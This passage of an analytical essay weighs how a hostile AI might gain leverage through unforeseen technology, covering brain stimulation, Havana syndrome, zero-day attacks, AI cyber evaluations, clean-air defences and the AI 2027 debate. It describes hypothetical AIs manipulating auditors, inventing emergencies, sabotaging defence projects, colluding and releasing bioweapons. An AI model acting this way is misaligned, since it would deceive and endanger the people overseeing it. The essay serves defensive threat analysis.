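Other methods act on neurons without going through the senses. Focused ultrasound concentrates sound waves on a small region of the brain through the skull. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that volunteers became slightly better at telling two nearby pinpricks apart when the researchers aimed ultrasound at the area that handles touch from the hand. Later experiments have produced changes that outlast the ultrasound by tens of minutes. Some results are hard to interpret because people can hear the equipment pulsing, and the sound itself affects the brain. Ultrasound needs no surgery, but somebody has to hold the source against the person's head, usually with gel, and aim it.

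Magnetic control is more selective and far more invasive. In 2024 a South Korean group led by Jinwoo Cheon reported in *Nature Nanotechnology* that it had controlled chosen neurons in mice. The group used a virus to give those neurons a gene for a channel that opens when something pulls on it. They then injected magnetic particles that attach to the channel, so that a rotating magnetic field could open it. Exciting one type of neuron roughly doubled the mice's food intake, and exciting another roughly halved it. These large changes in behaviour required genetically modifying each mouse and giving it an injection into the brain.

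Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT has built devices that resemble PauseAI's small machines much more closely. In 2025 the group reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that it had attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices into the brain, where they stimulated nearby neurons, powered by near-infrared light from outside the skull. Immune cells travel to inflamed tissue, so the researchers first had to inflame the region they wanted to reach. The devices are intended for medical use and might one day treat brain diseases without surgery.

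### How far this is from control

Suppose an AI tried to make the guards at a power station leave a gate unlocked. With ultrasound, it would have to get a transmitter onto each guard's head. With the magnetic method, it would have to modify their neurons. Sarkar's devices would require an injection, inflammation in the right part of the brain and a light source. The AI would also have to identify which neurons to stimulate. Researchers have located small groups of neurons in mice that hunger partly depends on, but nobody has found neurons that would make a person leave a particular gate unlocked.

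An attacker can easily communicate with the guards and may not need to control many of them. If each of 100 guards independently had a 2% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that at least one would agree is about 87%. The persuasion trials report average shifts in opinion, so they are a poor guide to how easily the most persuadable guard could be swayed. But approaching 100 people is also risky for the attacker. If each independently had a 5% chance of reporting the attempt, the chance that nobody would report it is less than 1%.

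These experiments show only a minimum for how much human brains can be influenced, and a superintelligence might find a method that achieves more. It would still have to test the method on people, though, and every technique described here required measurements on living brains or thousands of conversations. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could hold those conversations without anyone noticing, but trials of an injected device would be much harder to hide.

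### When the target is the defender

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far hasn't found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Slowing the AI down was a better defence, although a slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Waiting before acting on an AI's advice should also help. If 60% of the effect disappears within a month, an organisation could wait that long before taking any step it can't reverse. This wouldn't work in an emergency, so a manipulative AI would have good reason to invent one.

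The image attacks are fragile because the alteration has to line up with the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues used upside-down alterations as a control because flipping them largely destroys their effect on programs. Software that slightly shifted or redrew every picture before showing it might spoil many attacks, unless the attacker had prepared for that. Keeping recordings of people's brain activity private would also deny an attacker the data that Gaziv and colleagues needed.

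Physical limits on these devices help defenders. Ultrasound at these frequencies crosses an air gap very badly, metal screens can block radio waves, and an opaque hat would block near-infrared light. Ordinary screens do little against slowly changing magnetic fields, but the field of a small magnet falls with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousandth as strong. Defenders can also inspect anything that has to enter the body, such as medicines and injections. None of these measures requires them to know what the device would make people do.

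But a defence only works if somebody wants to use it. A person with a virus on her computer wants to get rid of it, whereas a person whom an AI has persuaded to trust it may turn off the monitoring herself and think this sensible. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI whose aims differ from its makers' might target the people who audit AI systems. Organisations could reduce this risk by setting some rules before anyone talks to the AI, and by giving a veto to people who never talk to it.

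They could also compare people who have been exposed to an AI with people who haven't, just as the trials do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* in something that varies between people with standard deviation *σ*, each group needs about

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

members. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 13 points takes only about 85 people in each group to detect. A shift of 1.9 points takes about 4,000, and a bias that turns a 50% choice into a 52% choice takes about 10,000 choices in each group. So defenders could detect strong influence on many people without knowing how it works, provided that they assign people at random and the attacker can't reach the comparison group. The method would miss an attack on one important official.

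### Havana syndrome

After almost ten years, American officials still disagree about whether a suspected device of this kind has hurt anyone. In late 2016 US diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, severe headaches and other symptoms like those of a head injury, and others later reported similar symptoms around the world. There were more than 1,500 reports in a decade, and 334 people had sought care through the military health system by 2024, according to CBS News' *Sens. Jeanne Shaheen, Susan Collins urge Pentagon not to sideline Havana Syndrome*.

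Early official views differed. According to Business Standard's *The mystery of the 'Havana Syndrome'* (2026), a review of a book that blames Russia, an internal FBI report in 2019 suggested "social contagion". David Relman, a Stanford professor of medicine, led two expert panels that reported in 2020 and 2022. He told CBS News, in *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*, that both panels had found radio-frequency or microwave energy to be the most plausible explanation for some of the cases.

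US intelligence agencies, however, judged in 2023 that a foreign adversary was very unlikely to be responsible. Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* recounts that a 2024 Canadian government report cited this judgment when it concluded that no foreign actor had harmed Canada's diplomats. In January 2025 the US agencies broadly repeated their judgment, though an official said that analysts couldn't rule out a foreign role in a small number of cases.

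Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, rescinded those two assessments in June 2026. At a hearing that March, she and three other agency heads had said that the 2025 one should be withdrawn, while the director of the CIA deferred to her. Lillis (2026) reports in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* that a memo from Gabbard's office accused the assessments of leaving out relevant intelligence, suppressing other analyses and relying on an ethically flawed medical study. Withdrawing them did not establish that anyone had attacked American staff, and Lillis reports that analysts still strongly disagree.

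The earlier doubts arose partly because nobody knew of a suitable weapon, which CBS News' *Military personnel with Havana Syndrome injuries* describes as the government's long-standing position. The National Security Agency has confirmed a 2014 reference to a high-powered microwave weapon linked to a hostile country, but the CIA thought such a weapon would have to be as big as a truck. These officials thought an attack unlikely because they knew of no suitable weapon, which resembles the unknown-technology argument in reverse.

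According to Lillis, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon bought device through undercover operation*, government investigators paid at least $10 million for a device near the end of the Biden administration, and the Defense Department spent more than a year testing it. The device produces pulsed radio waves, contains some Russian parts and could fit in a backpack. CBS News' confidential sources say that the military tested it on rats and sheep. A central question was still how a portable device could be powerful enough to cause the reported injuries.

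Finding such a device makes an attack more likely but doesn't prove one. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that somebody used a weapon like this on American staff. She thinks investigators would have an 80% chance of finding a device if that were true, and a 20% chance if it were false, because countries develop many weapons they never use. After the discovery she should put the probability at

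0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

These numbers are invented, and much of the real dispute is about what they should be.

Medical evidence hasn't settled the matter either. Victims had different symptoms, and some weren't tested until long after they fell ill. Officials have said that other causes explain the vast majority of cases, which leaves dozens unexplained. If 30 of 1,500 reports (2%) were real attacks, a study of the whole group could easily miss them. An energy weapon would leave no bullet or chemical behind. A sensor recording of a strong pulse at the moment somebody fell ill would be far better evidence than a brain scan taken weeks later.

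The suspected weapon would use radio waves, which physicists have understood for more than a century, so it would not even be an unconceived technology. New reports are no easier to judge. Blick's *Un mal mystérieux frappe de nouveaux responsables américains* ("A mysterious illness strikes new American officials") relays a journalist's claim that the Walter Reed military hospital has treated at least six people with suspicious symptoms since the summer of 2026. The hospital had not confirmed this. The journalist also reports that two of those affected are senior officials who work on directed-energy weapons. An enemy might well target such people, but they are also more likely than most to suspect an energy weapon when they fall ill.

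## Software attacks that defenders did not foresee

A software attack, unlike a pulse of energy, usually leaves files and logs, so investigators can often work out months later when it began and which machines it reached. Computer security therefore has more measurements of attacks unknown to the defender than any other field. However, these attacks used kinds of technology that people had already conceived of.

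### The life of a zero-day

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, divide the life of a software flaw into stages, whose order can vary. A programmer makes a mistake in a popular product, and an attacker finds it and begins to use it. Later the maker learns of the flaw, somebody discloses it to the public, and the maker releases a fix. The danger ends only when the last vulnerable machine has the fix. Bilge and Dumitras count an attack as zero-day if it begins before public disclosure.

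A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before the flaw is publicly disclosed. To measure how long these attacks last, researchers used records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. Symantec had logged the program files that consenting customers downloaded, including files nobody suspected at the time. The researchers searched the log for the first appearance of malicious files linked to flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Files linked to 18 flaws had appeared before disclosure. For 11 of those flaws, nobody had previously known of a zero-day attack.

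The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before disclosure. The shortest lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months, though some may have begun before the log did. Attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Attackers have good reason to use a new flaw sparingly, because it could cost up to $500,000 and heavy use makes discovery more likely. After disclosure, other criminals reused the attacks, and the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

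Suppose an attacker uses an undisclosed software flaw to attack three computers a day for 312 days, or 936 in all. Then somebody discloses the flaw, attacks become 1,000 times as frequent, and victims take six weeks to install the fix. That adds 126,000 attacks, so more than 99% of the total come after the flaw is public. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 312 days.) Each early attack may still do more damage, because the attacker picks the targets.

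More recent counts suggest that people can predict roughly how many zero-days attackers will use in a year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Nobody could have named those 90 beforehand, but the yearly count had been between 60 and 100 for the previous four years.

Attackers also start sooner than they used to. Google estimates that the average time from a fix to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that the attack came before the fix. A few very early attacks can make the average negative even if most attacks come after the fix. For example, the average is −7 days if attackers use one flaw 97 days before its fix and nine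 others three days after theirs.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. According to the full report from Garrity's company, VulnCheck, attackers had used 23% of the flaws by the day the flaw got its public identifier, another 15% within a month, 32% later in the first year and 30% after more than a year. Not all of the 23% are zero-days, because some makers had published a warning before the identifier appeared, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine for *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. But nobody can count zero-day attacks that are still secret.

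### Not knowing and not acting

A victim may also take a long time to notice an intruder. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found a median delay of 146 days in 2015 and 14 days in 2025, SecurityWeek reports. Part of the fall may be because some criminals announce themselves with a ransom demand. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median in espionage cases was still 122 days. Spies often hide in routers and similar equipment, which usually can't run ordinary monitoring software. One family of malicious programs went unnoticed for nearly 400 days, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

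Unlike these delays, the delay in installing fixes mostly doesn't come from ignorance. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Verizon, a telecoms company that studies data breaches every year, checked how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with that list in 2025. They fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Software flaws became the most common way into a victim's network, at 31% of breaches. Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports.

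*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that Abbasi's company, Qualys, analysed for Verizon. The number of cases, counting each flaw listed by CISA once for every machine that had it, grew by 78% in a year to 527 million. Organisations fixed more of them than ever, but 35% were still open four weeks after the flaw was listed, and about 9% seemed likely to stay open indefinitely. Qualys sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in calling the problem urgent. Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to repair, compared with Verizon's 43. The two figures probably use different definitions, since a company might fix half of its machines in nine days and need six weeks to reach the last one.

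Ignorance of the flaw explains a smaller share of successful attacks than the unknown-technology argument implies. It matters most to the best defenders. A company that installs every fix within a day is exposed mainly to zero-days, while one that takes six weeks is also exposed to criminals who learn of flaws from public reports. But even the best defenders can be breached through a flaw they don't know about. An extortion group began using flaws in Oracle's business software no later than 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a fix that even a well-run customer could install. Charrier and colleagues found suspicious activity going back to 10 July.

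### What AI changed in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed a second test that simulated an industrial control system.

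Progress since then has been fast. In May a newer Mythos model finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially beat that trend.

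But the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the AI faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. In Lohn's model from the mathematical section, this is equivalent to setting the detection rate *λ* to zero. The AI also started with access to the network. The results are good evidence that AI can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has got in. AISI said in its April report that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended networks, and it was still using networks without active defenders in July.

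Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, report that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it thought the model was so good at attacking software. About 50 partners got access, and within weeks they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finding flaws used to be the slow part of improving security, but checking, disclosing and fixing them is now slower.

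Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with disclosed flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
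| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic found no more flaws. The actual time would probably be somewhat shorter, because Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about.

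In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had fixes, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details. A shortage of people to write fixes would explain much of the shortfall. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that some programmes that reward people for finding flaws have closed because they received too many reports to handle.

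By mid-2026, this surge in discoveries had not produced a matching rise in attacks. Garrity found evidence that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI (1.3%), about the same share as for all flaws. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, while the number known to be used by attackers grew by 10%. He concluded that people had exaggerated AI's effect so far. He may be right, but his figures also show that attackers often begin using a flaw more than a year after publication, so it is early to judge.

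Defenders with early access also have limited time before attackers get similar models. Criminals can most easily get open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, these models were about seven months behind the leading ones on the 32-step network. They were about four months behind on AISI's other cyber tests. An attempt at the network cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the cheapest open-weight model, though the cheaper model may have been less capable.

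If open-weight models took seven months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so in early November 2026. On 2 November, about 88% of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed still had no known fix, so seven months would not be enough for most of the affected projects. Defenders could have longer, because AISI warns that the earlier gap may not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview.

Early access can help an organisation more if it is able to act on what it learns. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading AI models to look for set-up mistakes in a test version of their research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

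### Well-kept and neglected systems

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends heavily on which defenders are being considered. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI would affect each. He concluded that there is no single answer. For instance, defenders can observe and design their own networks, but attackers can choose whom to strike and when.

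The best case for defence is that the maker of a program has the source code and can search it for flaws before any customer or attacker has the program. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* gives the example of Google using AI to find a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed. The developers fixed it before release. A company that did this for all its software could in principle reach the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model where extra effort on both sides helps the defender.

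Sustained defensive work may already be making web browsers safer. They accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days attackers used in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that efforts to harden browsers are working, though they also think attackers have become better at hiding.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is mainly about what it calls "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

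Many of these organisations have been safe because skilled criminals are scarce and can earn more elsewhere. Suppose an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000 and would lose money on average. If AI can do the work for $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's defences are as good as before. A criminal could then profitably attack thousands of similar companies.

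The paper also expects AI to let attackers exploit new flaws sooner. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists and can target customers who have not yet installed the fix. If defenders find more flaws, the damage could therefore fall at organisations that update promptly, such as Google, and rise at those that update late, such as a small hospital.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who wants one company's designs must get past that company's defences, however well others are defended. An attacker who wants money or wants to disrupt a whole country can pick the weakest targets. Lohn notes that the systems in American critical infrastructure, including water and transport, are too numerous and varied to defend well everywhere. A hostile AI seeking leverage over people would have little reason to start with the best-defended networks.

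### From software to physical inventions

Software defenders survive surprises partly because makers can fix flaws and copy each fix to every customer at almost no cost. A vaccine, the closest biological equivalent, costs more to copy. Many physical weapons would leave defenders nothing to fix, as Frisch and Peierls recognised when they ruled out shelters against the atomic bomb.

Computer owners can also recover from an attack by wiping the infected machine and reloading its files from a backup, if the backup survives. Kutscher reports that ransom gangs increasingly destroy backups to prevent this, which suggests that victims rely heavily on them. No one can restore a dead person, and ecologists could restore a damaged ecosystem only slowly and in part, if at all.

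Most new software flaws are also of known kinds. Errors in how programs handle memory, which programmers have known about for decades, made up about 35% of the zero-days used in 2025. Charrier and colleagues describe other common mistakes as basic and fixable. Because the same kinds of flaw recur, one repair, such as Anderson's compiler, can remove many that nobody has found. Defenders have no such record of past flaws for a technology that nobody has conceived. Software is also easier to change than the human immune system or the atmosphere, because people wrote it.

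Physical inventions would lack some of the features that make software useful to attackers. A criminal can copy an attack program for free and use it on another continent within seconds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas a cyberattack needs only a laptop. Most other physical inventions would also give defenders something to watch for. The main exception would be a self-replicator, which could spread almost as easily as a program once somebody had built it.

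Institutions would probably be slow to respond to new physical weapons too. Organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing fixes for software flaws that criminals were already using, even though most of those fixes could simply be downloaded. Somebody would first have to invent a remedy for a new physical weapon, and a factory would then have to make it.

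## Defences that do not require knowing the attack

A threat-agnostic defence works against a whole class of attacks without identifying the particular one, so people can install it years ahead, before anyone knows what the weapon will be. An air filter, for example, catches particles according to their size and how they move, so it works as well on a new virus as on a known one.

### Cleaning the air

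*Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) argues for cleaning indoor air before any outbreak. The most contagious diseases tend to travel through the air, and people spend about 90% of their time indoors. Equipment that runs every day also works against a disease that spreads before anyone has symptoms, and it doesn't reveal to attackers which pathogens the defenders fear most.

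Engineers compare the methods in equivalent air changes per hour. One air change supplies as much clean air as the room holds. A lamp that kills viruses counts as the amount of clean air that would have had the same effect. If a sick person releases *G* infectious particles an hour into a well-mixed room of volume *V* with *N* air changes an hour, the concentration settles at

*C* = *G*/(*NV*).

Going from two air changes to eight therefore removes three-quarters of what everyone else would have breathed in.

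Opening windows can bring in more fresh air than mechanical ventilation. In eight hospitals, open windows and doors gave a median of 28 air changes an hour, compared with the 12 that mechanical ventilation usually provides in high-risk hospital areas. During a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, 14 to 15 air changes an hour in the classrooms cut infections among close contacts by 97%. But heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive in most climates, and people close windows when they are cold.

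Filters avoid much of that cost by cleaning air that is already indoors. A HEPA filter removes 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. Smaller and larger particles are easier to catch, so an attacker couldn't get past the filter by changing the particles' size. In a laboratory test, one air change through a HEPA filter cleared 85% of coronavirus particles, and seven, over about 36 minutes, cleared 99.97%.

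Germicidal ultraviolet light damages microbes so that they can't reproduce. Older lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers put them inside air ducts or aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, which penetrates human tissue much less, so they can shine on an occupied room. An American body that advises on workplace exposure has raised its eight-hour limit for this light about sevenfold for eyes and twentyfold for skin, according to *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*. The lamps can also produce ozone, which reacts with other indoor chemicals to form fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, measured the ozone and particles produced by commercial lamps in a small conference room.

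The review *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* finds that low doses of ultraviolet light inactivate respiratory viruses with an outer envelope, but that inactivating fungi and especially bacterial spores takes much higher doses. An attacker who knew that ultraviolet lamps were in use could choose a spore, though spores are large enough for filters to catch easily.

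### What happened in care homes

Preventing infections in a building full of people has proved much harder than killing viruses in a laboratory. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and ran ultraviolet devices in the communal areas of one zone for six weeks. After a two-week break, they switched to the other zone. Over 110 weeks, residents had 248 respiratory infections with the devices off and 227 with them on.

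The infection rate was 9% lower with the devices on, but the uncertainty ran from 23% lower to 9% higher, so the result wasn't statistically significant. The researchers added a different analysis because the trial had run much longer than planned, and it found a significant reduction of 12% in weekly infections. They estimate that the devices would prevent 92 infections per 1,000 residents a year. The homes had 179 devices and about 360 residents, so if the estimate is right, it takes five or six devices to prevent one infection a year.

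Other results are mixed:

- *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a study of 81 nursing homes that put ultraviolet lamps in their air-conditioning systems. COVID-19 cases didn't fall significantly, and deaths didn't change.
- A Danish trial, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, linked far-UVC lamps to fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. But homes with lamps only in common rooms did better than homes that also had them in bedrooms. The researchers hadn't assigned homes at random, so other differences between the homes might explain some of this.
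- A French trial put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid filters inside some of them to block the ultraviolet light, so that nobody could tell which were working. Its plan, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, had the second of two winters ending in April 2026.

Lamps in a care home's dining room can't stop infections that people catch in bedrooms, so weak results in care homes don't show that clean air is useless. If 30% of infections happened in rooms with lamps, and the lamps prevented half of those, the total would fall by only 15%. The Australian trial could easily have missed an effect that small. Stopping a pandemic would require clean air nearly everywhere people meet. Lerner and colleagues point out that equipment running every day in so many places has to be cheap to operate, quiet and safe for decades.

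An engineered pathogen would probably be harder to stop than the ones in these trials. Infected people might shed more of it, or a smaller dose might be enough to infect someone. In a standard model of airborne infection, a person who breathes in *d* infectious doses has a 1 − exp(−*d*) chance of catching the disease. If *d* is 0.1, removing three-quarters of the particles cuts the chance from 9.5% to 2.5%. If the pathogen is 50 times as infectious, so that *d* is 5, removing the same share cuts the chance only from 99% to 71%.

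### Masks and an early alarm

Good masks can reduce the dose much further. In the United States, an N95 mask has to stop at least 95% of test particles, and reusable rubber respirators can take better filters. Fit often matters more than the filter. If a twentieth of the air leaks in around the edges, even a perfect filter reduces the dose only twentyfold. A stock of respirators would let hospital staff and power-station workers keep working through an epidemic that nobody could treat. But Lerner and colleagues expect that many people would refuse to wear masks before any outbreak, and that wearing them then would harm education and the economy. Somebody would therefore have to raise an alarm before the public started wearing them.

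The usual tests can't detect a new disease, because they look for known genetic sequences. Analysts can instead read all the genetic fragments in sewage or air samples and look for any sequence that keeps becoming more common. They don't have to recognise the sequence, since steady exponential growth is suspicious in itself.

The cost depends on how early the alarm has to come. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a day and investigates a sequence once it has seen it ten times. If everyone in a city were infected, one fragment in 100,000 would come from the pathogen. The laboratory would then notice the outbreak when about 0.1% of the city was infected, or 0.01% if it read ten times as many fragments. If cases double every three days, the extra reading gives ten more days of warning. If they double daily, it gives only a little over three. An attacker who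 released the pathogen in many cities at once would leave even less time to react.

### Refuges, stockpiles and separate systems

Some protections depend even less on knowing the attack. A sealed refuge with filtered air protects the people inside from anything that has to reach them through air, water or contact. Storing enough food is manageable, since 100 people eat roughly 20 tonnes of dry food a year, but the supplies have to outlast the threat. Two years' worth might be enough for an epidemic, whereas mirror bacteria established in the soil could still be there when the food ran out. Stocks of medicines, seeds and spare parts also speed up recovery from many kinds of damage, if enough people survive to use them.

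Infrastructure is harder to destroy if it is spread out. Suppose a country runs its water supply from one control centre with a 10% chance of failing in an attack. If ten regions instead run their own supplies, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails rises to 65%, but the chance that all ten fail drops to one in ten billion. This assumes the failures are independent, which they won't be if every region uses the same software. When the main fear is irreversible damage, it is worth accepting more small failures to make a total failure much less likely.

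Programmers use a similar approach, called sandboxing, to restrict what a program can reach. If a document viewer can open only the document on the screen, an unknown flaw in the viewer exposes only that document. The sandbox can have flaws too, but programmers can keep it small, like the security-critical core that Anderson suggested.

These defences would not stop an attacker who targeted the survivors directly. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) suggests that a hostile AI could keep a list of everyone who uses air filters and send drones to kill them after releasing a virus.

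### If both sides have powerful AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI that controls much of the world releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* that defences would speed up too, and that the second-strongest AI would fit sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

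Buterin roughly estimates that better air quality could cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests that let infected people know to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Each patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

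No measurements support these estimates, and the result is sensitive to the first one. If better air reached only 70% of the places where people infect one another, each patient would still infect about 1.6 others and the disease would keep spreading. If it reduced transmission by only 9%, the fall in infections in the Australian trial, each patient would infect about three. Cleaner air would still slow the disease, but the other measures would have to be much better than Buterin assumes to stop it.

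He claims that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. This would restrain a patient AI better than one that expected its owners to delete it soon. He doesn't expect people to come through such an attack unharmed.

The plan works only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control run physical security, the AI can't hack every country's defences at once, and it hasn't persuaded people that they don't need defences. Buterin is optimistic about preventing hacking because he expects developers with good AI to find nearly all the flaws in critical code before they release it. He argues that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. That is a good consistency argument, but his evidence that code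 is becoming more secure is a graph based on an AI chatbot's survey of past bug rates. He wants people to have their own AI to check what other AIs tell them, as a defence against persuasion.

Kokotajlo agrees that reality would probably be messier than the scenario, and that a friendly AI with its own company could foil any particular plan if it prepared in time. His main objection is that there would be no such AI. He expects leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. Making an AI trustworthy would also probably set a company back by more than three months, and he thinks a six-month lead is already too large to overcome. The only AI able to build Buterin's defences would then be the hostile one, which could sabotage them.

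Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks six months matters much less, because rolling out physical infrastructure takes years. Both could be right, depending on how long each side needs. Suppose the defenders' AI is *L* months behind, the defences take *b* months to install, and the attacker needs *a* months to prepare its attack. The defences are ready in time if

*L* + *b* < *a*.

If defenders start six months after the attackers and need a year to install their defences, they will finish in time to stop an attack that takes two years to prepare, but not one that takes nine months. They can avoid the six-month lag by installing existing filters before either side's AI is built.

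Davidson also suggests that the company's staff check for sabotage by asking their AI for the 50 most promising defence projects, asking human experts for 50 more, and investigating if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. He expects the AI to run plenty of impressive defence projects and neglect only those that would stop it.

A defence is harder for an AI to sabotage if people can check it themselves. A technician can test an air filter with a particle counter, even if a hostile AI designed the filter, but an AI-designed vaccine for an unknown virus would be harder to check. The simplest defences therefore depend least on the AI being trustworthy.

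Eli Lifland, another author of the scenario, thinks being able to tell which AIs are trustworthy matters more than being able to build a trustworthy one as capable as a person. Lukas Finnveden warns that several hostile AIs might cooperate against people and divide what they took. Davidson replies that an AI might prefer a deal with people, because they have courts to enforce their promises. A rival AI might also expose the conspiracy in return for a reward, though people would need a way to judge whether it was telling the truth.

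Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why, if defensive AI tends to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of delusions they had picked up from chatbots. One example doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a possible defence can go unbuilt because nobody has been willing to pay for it.

Surviving an attack is also only part of winning a war. Kokotajlo points out that even if France's power grid resisted every hacking attempt, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Filters and secure software might prevent a sudden collapse, but France would need its own army to stop the robots.

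### Copying the attacker's strategy

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a more general argument for parity in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

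Christiano assumes that for any strategy an untrustworthy AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to do with it. Suppose a hostile AI starts with 1% of the world's resources, and 99 groups of people with trustworthy AI have 1% each. If every group can do whatever the hostile AI does, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

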